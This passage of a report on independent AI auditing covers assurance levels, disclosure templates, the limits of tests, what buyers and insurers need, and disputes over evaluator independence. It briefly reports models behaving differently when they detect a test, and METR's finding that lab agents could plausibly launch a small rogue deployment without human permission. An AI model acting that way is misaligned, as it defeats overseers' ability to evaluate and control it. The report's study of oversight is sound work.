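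At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the lab is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, use logs that reveal tampering, and rely on hardware that can provide cryptographic evidence of what it is running. They offer rewards to whistleblowers and take some chips apart to look for modifications. This level borrows from arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. Auditors could certify that a lab had complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion, but they could still miss an entirely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

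| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

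Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a lab says: "No model we run, for customers or internally, can carry out a serious cyberattack without our safeguards stopping it."

An AAL-1 team spends three weeks testing the public model on a few hundred hacking tasks, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. The model breaks into several practice networks with the safeguards off and refuses every task with them on. For the internal models, the team has only a written statement that the same safeguards apply. The team should therefore give the opinion that it found no way past the safeguards on the public model and did not examine the others. If an engineer had switched off the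 safeguards on a stronger research model, this opinion would still be accurate, but a reader who took it as support for the lab's whole claim would be wrong.

In an AAL-4 audit, the teams would start by using hardware records to find out what was running on each of the lab's machines. They would compare this with the lab's list of models and visit data centres unannounced to check the records. They would find the research model, test it as thoroughly as the public one, and search the logs for any period when its safeguards were off. If they found none, they could report that the safeguards had been on for every model throughout the audit, even if the lab had wanted to hide an exception.

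An AAL-4 auditor could confidently vouch for the words "no model we run". It would be harder to establish that the safeguards would stop any serious attack, because that depends on whether the auditors thought of the attacks a determined criminal would try. Full access to a model's internals gives auditors more ways to look for weaknesses, but they still can't tell from it when they have found every weakness.

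### The working conditions that AEF-1 requires

Most current work is well below AAL-4, and much of it doesn't claim to be an audit. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and others wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, addresses the more immediate question of whether an evaluator had reasonable conditions for doing its work.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what an evaluator needs. It needs at least open-ended access to query the model, so that it can follow up surprising answers instead of sending a fixed list of questions. Ideally it can also examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power and time to explore thoroughly and repeat tests. It must control the evaluation's scope and methods and the presentation of the results, and it must be open about its methods.

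Even when a lab doesn't meet the standard, readers can use it to measure the shortfall, as with SecureBio's hurried evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. But an evaluator with a month, ample computing power and complete freedom could still design a test that measures the wrong thing.

Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing, and many evaluators never get that access. In a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. This may not have made the joint results any worse, but an evaluator that can't run its own tests can't repeat them to check a result that looks wrong.

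### What a report should disclose

Readers also need to know how an evaluator reached its findings. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for this information, based on a review of 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. An evaluator can publish the completed template separately or as part of a longer report.

In an audit card, auditors identify themselves and describe their expertise. They state what they evaluated, how they did it, and what access, time and money they had. They also disclose how the lab or anyone else chose and paid them, and whether independent reviewers checked the work. Throughout, they justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also say what would make the findings out of date, such as further training or a new use for the model.

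Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The reports came from labs as well as outside evaluators. They averaged 1.25 for explaining what they had evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes scored zero on that last item, though these evaluators may have had good arrangements that their reports didn't describe.

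The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report with no outside review would still get full marks for review if it disclosed this and explained why. This makes the scores fairer to small organisations, but a careful account of a poor evaluation could outscore a sparse account of a good one.

Evaluators still disagree about how much to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends stating whether a test represents an ordinary user, an expert or someone with malicious intent, because a result for one may not apply to another. But a detailed account of how testers got a model to do something dangerous could help other people repeat it. Participants in discussions reported by the UK's AISI did not settle how much of this detail to publish, and they were unsure how flexible a common report template should be, since evaluations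 vary so much.

### Why many "AI audits" are not audits

Davis and colleagues found in their August 2026 review of system integration audits that researchers use the word "audit" loosely. System integration audits examine how an AI system's parts work together, and how the system fits with its users and with other systems. They matter because a safe part can fail in combination with others. Davis and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose control software changed without adequate review and whose pilots had no training in handling the resulting errors. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

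The team screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Only 44.8 per cent of these used the term "auditor", and they usually did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications. The documents described more than 28 approaches, from scorecards to simulations. They assessed 33 qualities, including accuracy, fairness and trust, and one audit listed 18 of these.

Davis and colleagues checked this work against three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system where the risk comes from the whole system. The last condition was easy to meet because the team had selected documents that covered more than the model. Most of the work failed the other two. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, often because only insiders had the necessary access, and fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to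 an established standard or certification. They therefore conclude that most of these "audits" are closer to evaluations. An auditor who helped build the system and chose the criteria for the occasion can still discover useful things about it, but outsiders have little reason to rely on that person's opinion as an audit.

The review is weaker evidence about the evaluators that now test frontier models. Its searches took place in November 2024, almost two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach without applying an existing one, and only 29.3 per cent dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Healthcare was the most common application. A document may also assign someone an auditor's duties without using the word "auditor". Still, a lab, a regulator or a journalist who reads that researchers have "audited" an AI system should ask who did the audit and against what standard.

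### The limits of the science

Even an independent auditor with a good standard has to rely on tests, and researchers don't yet know how far to trust them. The *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for a European standards body, lists qualities that tests should have, including internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it under the test conditions), external validity (the conclusion also holds outside those conditions) and reproducibility (another team can get the same result).

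External validity is a particular problem because people use the same model in many different ways. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that the usual large-scale tests hide these differences, while studies of real users show them in detail but are too small to cover many cases. They propose combining large trials with structured observation of how people use the systems. This is sensible for a hospital or an employer choosing a tool, but it helps less with rare catastrophes, which researchers can't safely wait to observe.

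Results also vary with the set-up. A model may fail a hacking task with a simple prompt but succeed when a skilled tester gives it better instructions, suitable tools and more attempts. Researchers call this effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". In a report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends careful elicitation, consistent procedures across models, suitable baselines and an analysis of statistical uncertainty. Without these, a difference between two labs' scores might only reflect a difference between their testers. Fathom adds that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update.

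It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model can do it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester didn't try the right approach. Running more tests reduces this uncertainty without removing it. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.997 to the power of 1,000). At that rate, a million such requests would lead to about 3,000 failures. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random, and once they find one that works, they can keep using it.

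These problems affect policy because several labs have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In a call for research to improve such tests, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role these promises give them.

The limits matter less for some audit questions than for others. An auditor can examine records and people's conduct, much as a financial auditor would, to determine whether a lab ran the tests it promised, obtained the approvals its policy requires, and released the same model it had tested. No current method can support a confident prediction about whether the model will be safe when millions of people use it. A careful auditor would separate these two kinds of question in the report.

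There is also little evidence on how well audit methods work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that few existing resources cover an evaluation from start to finish, and few come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

### Setting standards while practising

Several bodies are trying to supply the missing standards. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of nine countries and the European Union, has produced its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was seeking comments on a framework for evaluating AI in August 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports a systematic review. Researchers are putting the review's findings to experts in a Delphi study, which uses repeated rounds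 of questions to find out where they agree.

The usual argument against labs waiting for this work to finish before they hire auditors is that accountants and product testers also built their standards while practising, and that auditors learn what to check partly by checking it. The history that Brundage and colleagues recount gives this some support. A US law of 1926 made some aircraft certification compulsory, and the standards became much stricter after later accidents, including a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Financial auditors were already working when Enron collapsed, and the reforms that followed changed the rules they worked under. If inspectors and auditors had waited for complete standards, they would have lost much of the experience that improved those standards.

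But these professions often learned from failures that everyone could see. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to improve without a catastrophe forcing the change, so auditors will have to learn from smaller warning signs, as aviation does from near misses. They could study minor incidents, or have a second team repeat an assessment and publish any disagreement. Otherwise, a mistaken opinion about a rare danger could go unnoticed for years.

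The reply justifies starting now, but not issuing strong opinions while the methods are weak. Much of the public still believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise considerably less. Auditors call this an expectations gap. People who hear that an independent firm has audited an AI model may likewise assume that the model is safe, even if the auditors disclosed that they spent only three weeks on one version of it.

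## What do investors, insurers, business customers and users look for?

Investors, insurers, business customers and users use evaluations to decide whether to buy a lab's shares, insure losses from its models, sign a contract with it, or rely on a chatbot's answer. There is much more evidence about how these groups could use evaluations than about how they actually use them.

### Investors

US law requires a lab that sells shares to the public to disclose material risks, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. A safety problem can be material even to an investor with no particular interest in safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways a safety problem could cost shareholders money, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

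Anthropic described these risks to investors in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total.

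Several of Anthropic's warnings concern things that outside evaluators examine. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an opinion piece about the filing, picks out three: Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code. Anthropic also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a week later Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy would consider AI to have dramatically accelerated progress.

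The prospectus does cover outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators but won't carry out the rest of Amodei's plan for slower development unless the whole industry takes part. Investors can learn from this that the company expects some scrutiny, but they would need an evaluator's findings to judge how likely any of the listed risks are.

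OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus yet. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that OpenAI had filed for an offering by June and would probably sell shares in 2027. Companies can first submit a draft confidentially, so investors may have nothing to read even after a company files.

A long list of risks is also weak evidence of danger. Companies commonly disclose many risks before going public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that has disclosed a risk is better placed to defend itself if shareholders later sue, so it has good reason to include even remote ones. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, has not judged whether it is accurate or adequate. An accounting firm must audit the company's annual accounts,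 but no outside body has to sign an opinion on its statements about safety.

Investors would probably find an opinion of that kind most useful if it covered specific claims in the prospectus. For example, an auditor might confirm what share of its deployments Anthropic monitors, and report the figure in the same form every year. Investors could then see whether coverage was improving and compare it with that of other labs. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks would be harder to use, because few investors could work out what it meant for the company's costs.

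METR's November analysis came closer to what investors need than most evaluations do, because its finding about Anthropic's pace of development bears on a warning Anthropic had just added to its prospectus. But METR published before the share sale, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted. There is better evidence that investors respond to revenue, as thezvi reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic's value down by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter sales.

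Morningstar advised investors to look in Anthropic's prospectus for information about material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what the company could earn from its most capable models. Investors may therefore welcome an evaluator that prevents an expensive accident but dislike one that delays a release.

Anthropic's new shareholders also have little power to demand better evaluation. A company controlled by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. This arrangement could help directors keep a demanding evaluator when shareholders would prefer a faster release, but it also prevents outside shareholders from forcing them to hire one. In practice, investors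 who think the scrutiny is inadequate can complain or sell their shares.

Gadinis argues that this structure can protect Anthropic's promise to be trustworthy but can't fulfil it alone. He thinks monitoring is the company's weak point, because insiders at firms such as Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew about serious problems well before outsiders did. His examples support giving evaluators access to a lab's records and staff, because much of the evidence of a cover-up would be there. They don't show that an evaluator with that access would have found the problems in time.

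### Insurers

An insurer decides whether to cover a risk, how much to charge, where to cap payouts, and what to exclude. To set a price, its underwriters estimate how often customers will claim and how large the claims will be.

Suppose a retailer wants insurance for a customer-service chatbot, and the insurer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the chatbot will cause a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the insurer adds its expenses and a margin for profit and uncertainty to set the premium. If an evaluator convinces the insurer that the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000. A report that the chatbot is "safer than most" wouldn't help much, because the insurer needs a probability, or at least evidence to estimate one from.

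AI is also harder to insure because many companies use the same few models. Suppose the insurer sells 1,000 policies like the retailer's. If the chatbots fail independently, it can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. If they all run on one model and fail only because of a shared fault, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then receive 1,000 in one year, costing $5 billion. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. An evaluator could help by finding out which products depend on the same model or safeguard, even if it couldn't say exactly how likely that safeguard was to fail.

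Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly. They also recommend that governments require the frontier labs they buy from to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Two of the group work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market. Insurers' reluctance is also a problem for labs, and CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors it might not be able to insure itself adequately.

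At least one insurance product is built around an evaluation. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up. Armilla assesses a company's AI model before agreeing to cover it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected.

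Armilla's example shows that an insurer can use an evaluation when the risk is ordinary and measurable, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information. It is weaker evidence of demand for independent evaluators, because Armilla does the assessment itself and benefits when a customer buys the policy. It also doesn't show that an insurer would accept a report from METR or Apollo Research as a basis for covering a catastrophe. AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory, which would give insurers a much larger role, since they would assess labs with their own money at stake.

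### Business customers

A business customer decides whether to buy a model, which tasks to give it, and how closely staff should supervise it. An evaluation may be useful for one of these decisions and irrelevant to another. A bank that wants help with loan applications learns little from a test of whether the model can help someone develop a biological weapon. It needs to know whether the model makes mistakes about applicants' incomes or treats some groups unfairly.

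Kalkar and colleagues list what an evaluator should record so that buyers can tell whether a finding applies to them. The list includes the system's version and connected tools, its permitted and excluded uses, the data it receives, the people it affects, and who makes the final decisions. The evaluator should also state what it did not examine. The bank could compare this record with its own plans. It might see, for instance, that the evaluator tested the model with a loan officer checking every decision, but the bank plans to check only one in ten.

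Buyers can run some of these tests themselves. The bank could give the model several hundred old applications and compare its answers with what experienced staff decided. But Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that use AI rarely have access to the developer's information they would need for a fuller evaluation. The bank can't inspect how the lab trained the model or check how well it protects its systems from theft. It has to rely on the lab or on an evaluator with access to answer these questions.

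Procurement departments often handle such questions by asking suppliers for certificates, which an employee with no knowledge of AI can check. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate shows that an accredited body checked the company's processes for identifying and handling risks. It doesn't show that a particular model passed a test for dangerous capabilities, so it isn't proof that the model is safe.

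It is hard to find public examples of buyers refusing to purchase a frontier model without an outside safety evaluation. Contracts are usually private, so some buyers may require an evaluation without outsiders knowing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence, which suggests such requirements were not yet standard.

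Anthropic's sales also suggest that most customers don't wait for a thorough audit. According to Rijo, by the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. The company's retention figure implies that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of this growth came before Anthropic had announced any embedded evaluators, though these customers may have valued the outside testing that was available or done careful tests of their own.

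Customers seem to have had more practical complaints. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, slower growth than thezvi had hoped for. He attributes the slowdown to disappointing models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and problems with how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and adds that demand may also have been seasonal. This is one commentator's explanation, but customers can notice a disappointing model in daily use and read about data retention in a contract, while a weakness in an evaluator's methods is much harder for them to see.

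Gadinis argues that Anthropic's business depends on trust and predictability because its biggest clients are companies such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. These clients are regulated themselves and have a lot to lose from an unreliable supplier. If he is right, evaluations could matter more in future, and Anthropic should lose some sales after a serious adverse finding. Better evidence than this argument would be a large customer that cancelled a contract after such a finding, or agreed to pay more for a model with a stronger evaluation.

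### Users

Ordinary users decide whether to use a chatbot, what personal information to give it, and whether to act on its advice. Few will read a technical report first, but they can use a label, a short verdict or a news story if it is relevant to what they are doing. For example, someone asking about a medicine needs to know whether the chatbot gives reliable medical answers, so a label that covers only cybersecurity wouldn't help.

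Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of outside checks on AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine out of ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent favoured making developers meet "independent safety standards", even if this slowed AI development. They also cite a 2025 Fathom survey in which 56 per cent trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop the guardrails, 67 per cent had a positive impression of IVOs, and 70 per cent called them "an important first step".

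Kalkar and colleagues report these figures without the sample sizes or the full questions, so readers can't judge from their account how precise the results are or whether the wording encouraged a particular answer. Fathom also campaigns for IVOs. Many respondents had probably never heard of an IVO before the survey, so their answers would have depended heavily on Fathom's description.

The Quinnipiac result doesn't come from an advocate of IVOs, but it is about standards, not evaluators. A lab could meet an independent standard and still do all the testing itself. Both polls also measure support for a policy, and people who support such a policy don't necessarily check a model's evaluations before using it.

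Experiments with labels come closer to measuring what users would do. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a representative sample of 302 others. Participants said they trusted AI more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a certification label. The effect was greater when the stakes were high. In the interviews, the researchers found that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but did less to ease worries about how well the AI performed.

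This result is good news for certification if the label is accurate, but worrying if it isn't, because people gained the most trust in situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Participants were responding to described situations, so the study can't show how long the effect would last once someone had used a product and seen it make mistakes.

The study was designed to test whether a label made any difference, so it provides little evidence about whether people can distinguish a strong label from a weak one. Researchers could test this by showing the same chatbot to three randomly chosen groups, each with a different label. The labels would state that the company had reviewed its own product, that an outside team had tested it for three weeks, or that independent auditors inspected the company throughout the year. If all three labels raised trust by about the same amount, a lab that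 wanted users' trust would have little commercial reason to pay for the most demanding check.

### Who can judge an evaluator's work?

Insurers are in the best position to judge an evaluator's quality, at least for common losses. They employ people to assess risk, and their claims show whether the assessments were right. If an evaluator estimated a 1 per cent annual failure rate for 1,000 independent chatbots, the insurer would expect about 10 claims in a year. If it received 40, it would have strong reason to doubt the evaluator. Insurers can't use claims to check estimates of a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, so they would have to examine the evaluator's methods or rely on its reputation.

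A large business customer can check an evaluator's test results by repeating the test on its own tasks, but it can't repeat an inspection of the lab's internal systems. A small business with no technical staff would struggle even to repeat the test.

Big investment funds could hire specialists to read evaluators' reports, but they still wouldn't see the confidential evidence behind those reports. Most other investors depend on analysts and journalists, who often have to rely on the evaluator's reputation. Users depend almost entirely on reputation, which may come from unrelated work, so someone who has heard of Accenture but not METR still can't tell which is better at testing an AI model.

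## Can an evaluator be independent of the labs it examines?

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods, reach its conclusions and report them without pressure from the lab. No evaluator of an unreleased model is completely independent, because the lab owns the model. Evaluators rely on labs to different degrees and in up to four ways: a lab may pay them, select them, have personal ties to their staff, or supply the models and computing that their tests run on. METR takes no money from labs, but it can't test their unreleased models without their consent. Accenture could easily survive the loss of Anthropic's fees, but it also has a business promoting Anthropic's products.

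### How dependence can bias a finding

An evaluator paid by a lab may feel pressure to report a good result even if the lab never asks for one, because the lab decides whether to hire it again. That pressure can affect dozens of judgement calls, such as whether to describe three failures in 200 attempts as "rare" or to spend another week on an odd result. In CNBC (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency took its business to another. Koivula and Tlaie add that an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from a single lab, or hold shares in it. They cite research on financial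 auditing in which such incentives pushed findings towards what management wanted.

Selection can distort what the public learns even if every evaluator is honest and unpaid. Suppose five evaluators look at the same evidence, and three think the risk is acceptable while two don't. A lab that can guess their views will invite one of the three, and the public will see a favourable opinion. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers. After appointing an evaluator, a lab can also decide how much access to give it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access once SecureBio had finished reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason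 to be agreeable.

Personal ties can make an evaluator more willing to believe a lab. If an evaluator finds a gap in a lab's logs and a former colleague there says a software fault caused it, the evaluator may accept this, where they would have asked a stranger for proof. Evaluators may also have a personal stake in the lab, because they hope to work there later or because they used to work there and still own shares they can't yet sell.

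The last form of dependence is on infrastructure. METR lists 22 assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three, done without any company's involvement, all concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to work may avoid the tests most likely to annoy the lab. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument about "structural capture", in which people who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even though nobody censors them.

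The clearest evidence that this happens in AI evaluation comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could, but only a small one that would not be very robust.

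The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let any company drop out silently, objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Each of these choices is defensible, and the last is close to ordinary good editing, but they all favoured the companies, and METR made them without any reported instruction.

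### The dispute over METR

Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator in his essay of 12 September 2026, and critics began to question METR's independence within days. David Sacks and others objected to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses whether the labs pay METR, but the critics had mostly objected to other things.

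METR's funding rules are strict by the standards of the field. It can't accept donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Barnes described an earlier, looser policy under which METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR names The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

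METR also has much more money than it used to. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, CNBC reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Protos' article about the dispute, *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, doubles the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million. That is misleading, because donors may spread a commitment over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

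The free model use that METR gets from labs also has value. METR describes it as "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small units of text by which labs measure and charge for the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that a group that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independent, but he gives no calculation for that value. Free tokens for testing the lab's own model hardly benefit METR, since they only make the test possible. Tokens for METR's other research do benefit it, because it would otherwise have to buy them or do less research.

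The argument about METR's donors is more complicated. Its main subject is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Critics have reported these connections:

- Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR split off.
- METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme.
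- Coefficient Giving's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes reported that they had moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. It estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.
- Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

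Critics draw different conclusions from these links. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz's money and called for a congressional investigation. His post drew nearly 5 million views, but Protos said it had not verified his claims. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would end up with METR, but admits he can't prove it. He also thinks METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving.

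Moskovitz responded that the Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. These replies address the charge that someone is getting rich, but not the milder point that a foundation holding Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

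None of these critics has produced evidence that a donor asked METR for a favourable finding, or that METR changed a finding to please a donor. It also isn't obvious which findings the donors would prefer. Bass accuses the same network of paying for both frightening stories about AI and reassuring reviews of Anthropic. People who own part of Anthropic and also worry about AI catastrophe might welcome either kind of finding.

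The argument about personal ties is stronger because METR has conceded the facts. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. He also calls Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors a "malicious lie", but he has no direct evidence for this claim about Amodei's motives. The comparison is still a poor one, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

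In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. He finds a repeated pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman mapped these connections with a lot of help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes, so individual links need checking.

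Bak-Coleman says he is criticising the structure, not anyone's intentions. He borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of its staff's conflicts. He thinks they would, and asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with similar connections.

His objection is harder to answer than Bass's accusation, because METR could be honest and still fail the test. As a practical step, Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The review could show which METR employees have close ties to Anthropic and whether they work on Anthropic's assessments. That would tell outsiders more than another diagram of personal connections.

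### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Accenture has no reported place in this network of donors and friends, but it has commercial ties to Anthropic. Accenture said the partnership of 18 September 2026 would establish a team to work "alongside Anthropic's internal teams" to test models and safeguards.

Anthropic decided to fund Accenture's work directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but acknowledged that this shouldn't be permanent. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, it eventually wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, and until those exist it plans to vary the funding arrangements by evaluator. METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can do the same work for other labs and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, which slightly reduces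 each side's reliance on the other.

On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter asking labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". More than 100 AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The Straits Times reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

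Accenture appears to meet the first condition, and nothing public suggests that it breaks the third, but the second is a problem. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, their report could hurt Accenture's business of helping clients adopt Claude. Strictly separating the two teams would help, but the same executives would still be responsible for both.

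Accenture does better on a standard that Anthropic published in October, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture all of its planned $1 billion over five years, that would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. So Accenture can pass a test of financial dependence while failing a test of outside business. A lab could call an evaluator "independent" and the lab's critics could call it "conflicted" while agreeing on all the facts.

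The open letter isn't a neutral standard either, because the Forum's members include organisations that want the same work as Accenture, and the letter's condition about commercial business rules out large consultancies more readily than nonprofits. As reported, the letter also doesn't require evaluators to refuse ordinary fees from labs, and evaluators disagree about whether they should. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as they would be in an established industry. Working for free avoids one conflict of interest, but only evaluators with generous donors can afford it, which raises the questions about METR's donors again.

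### The Gujarat experiment

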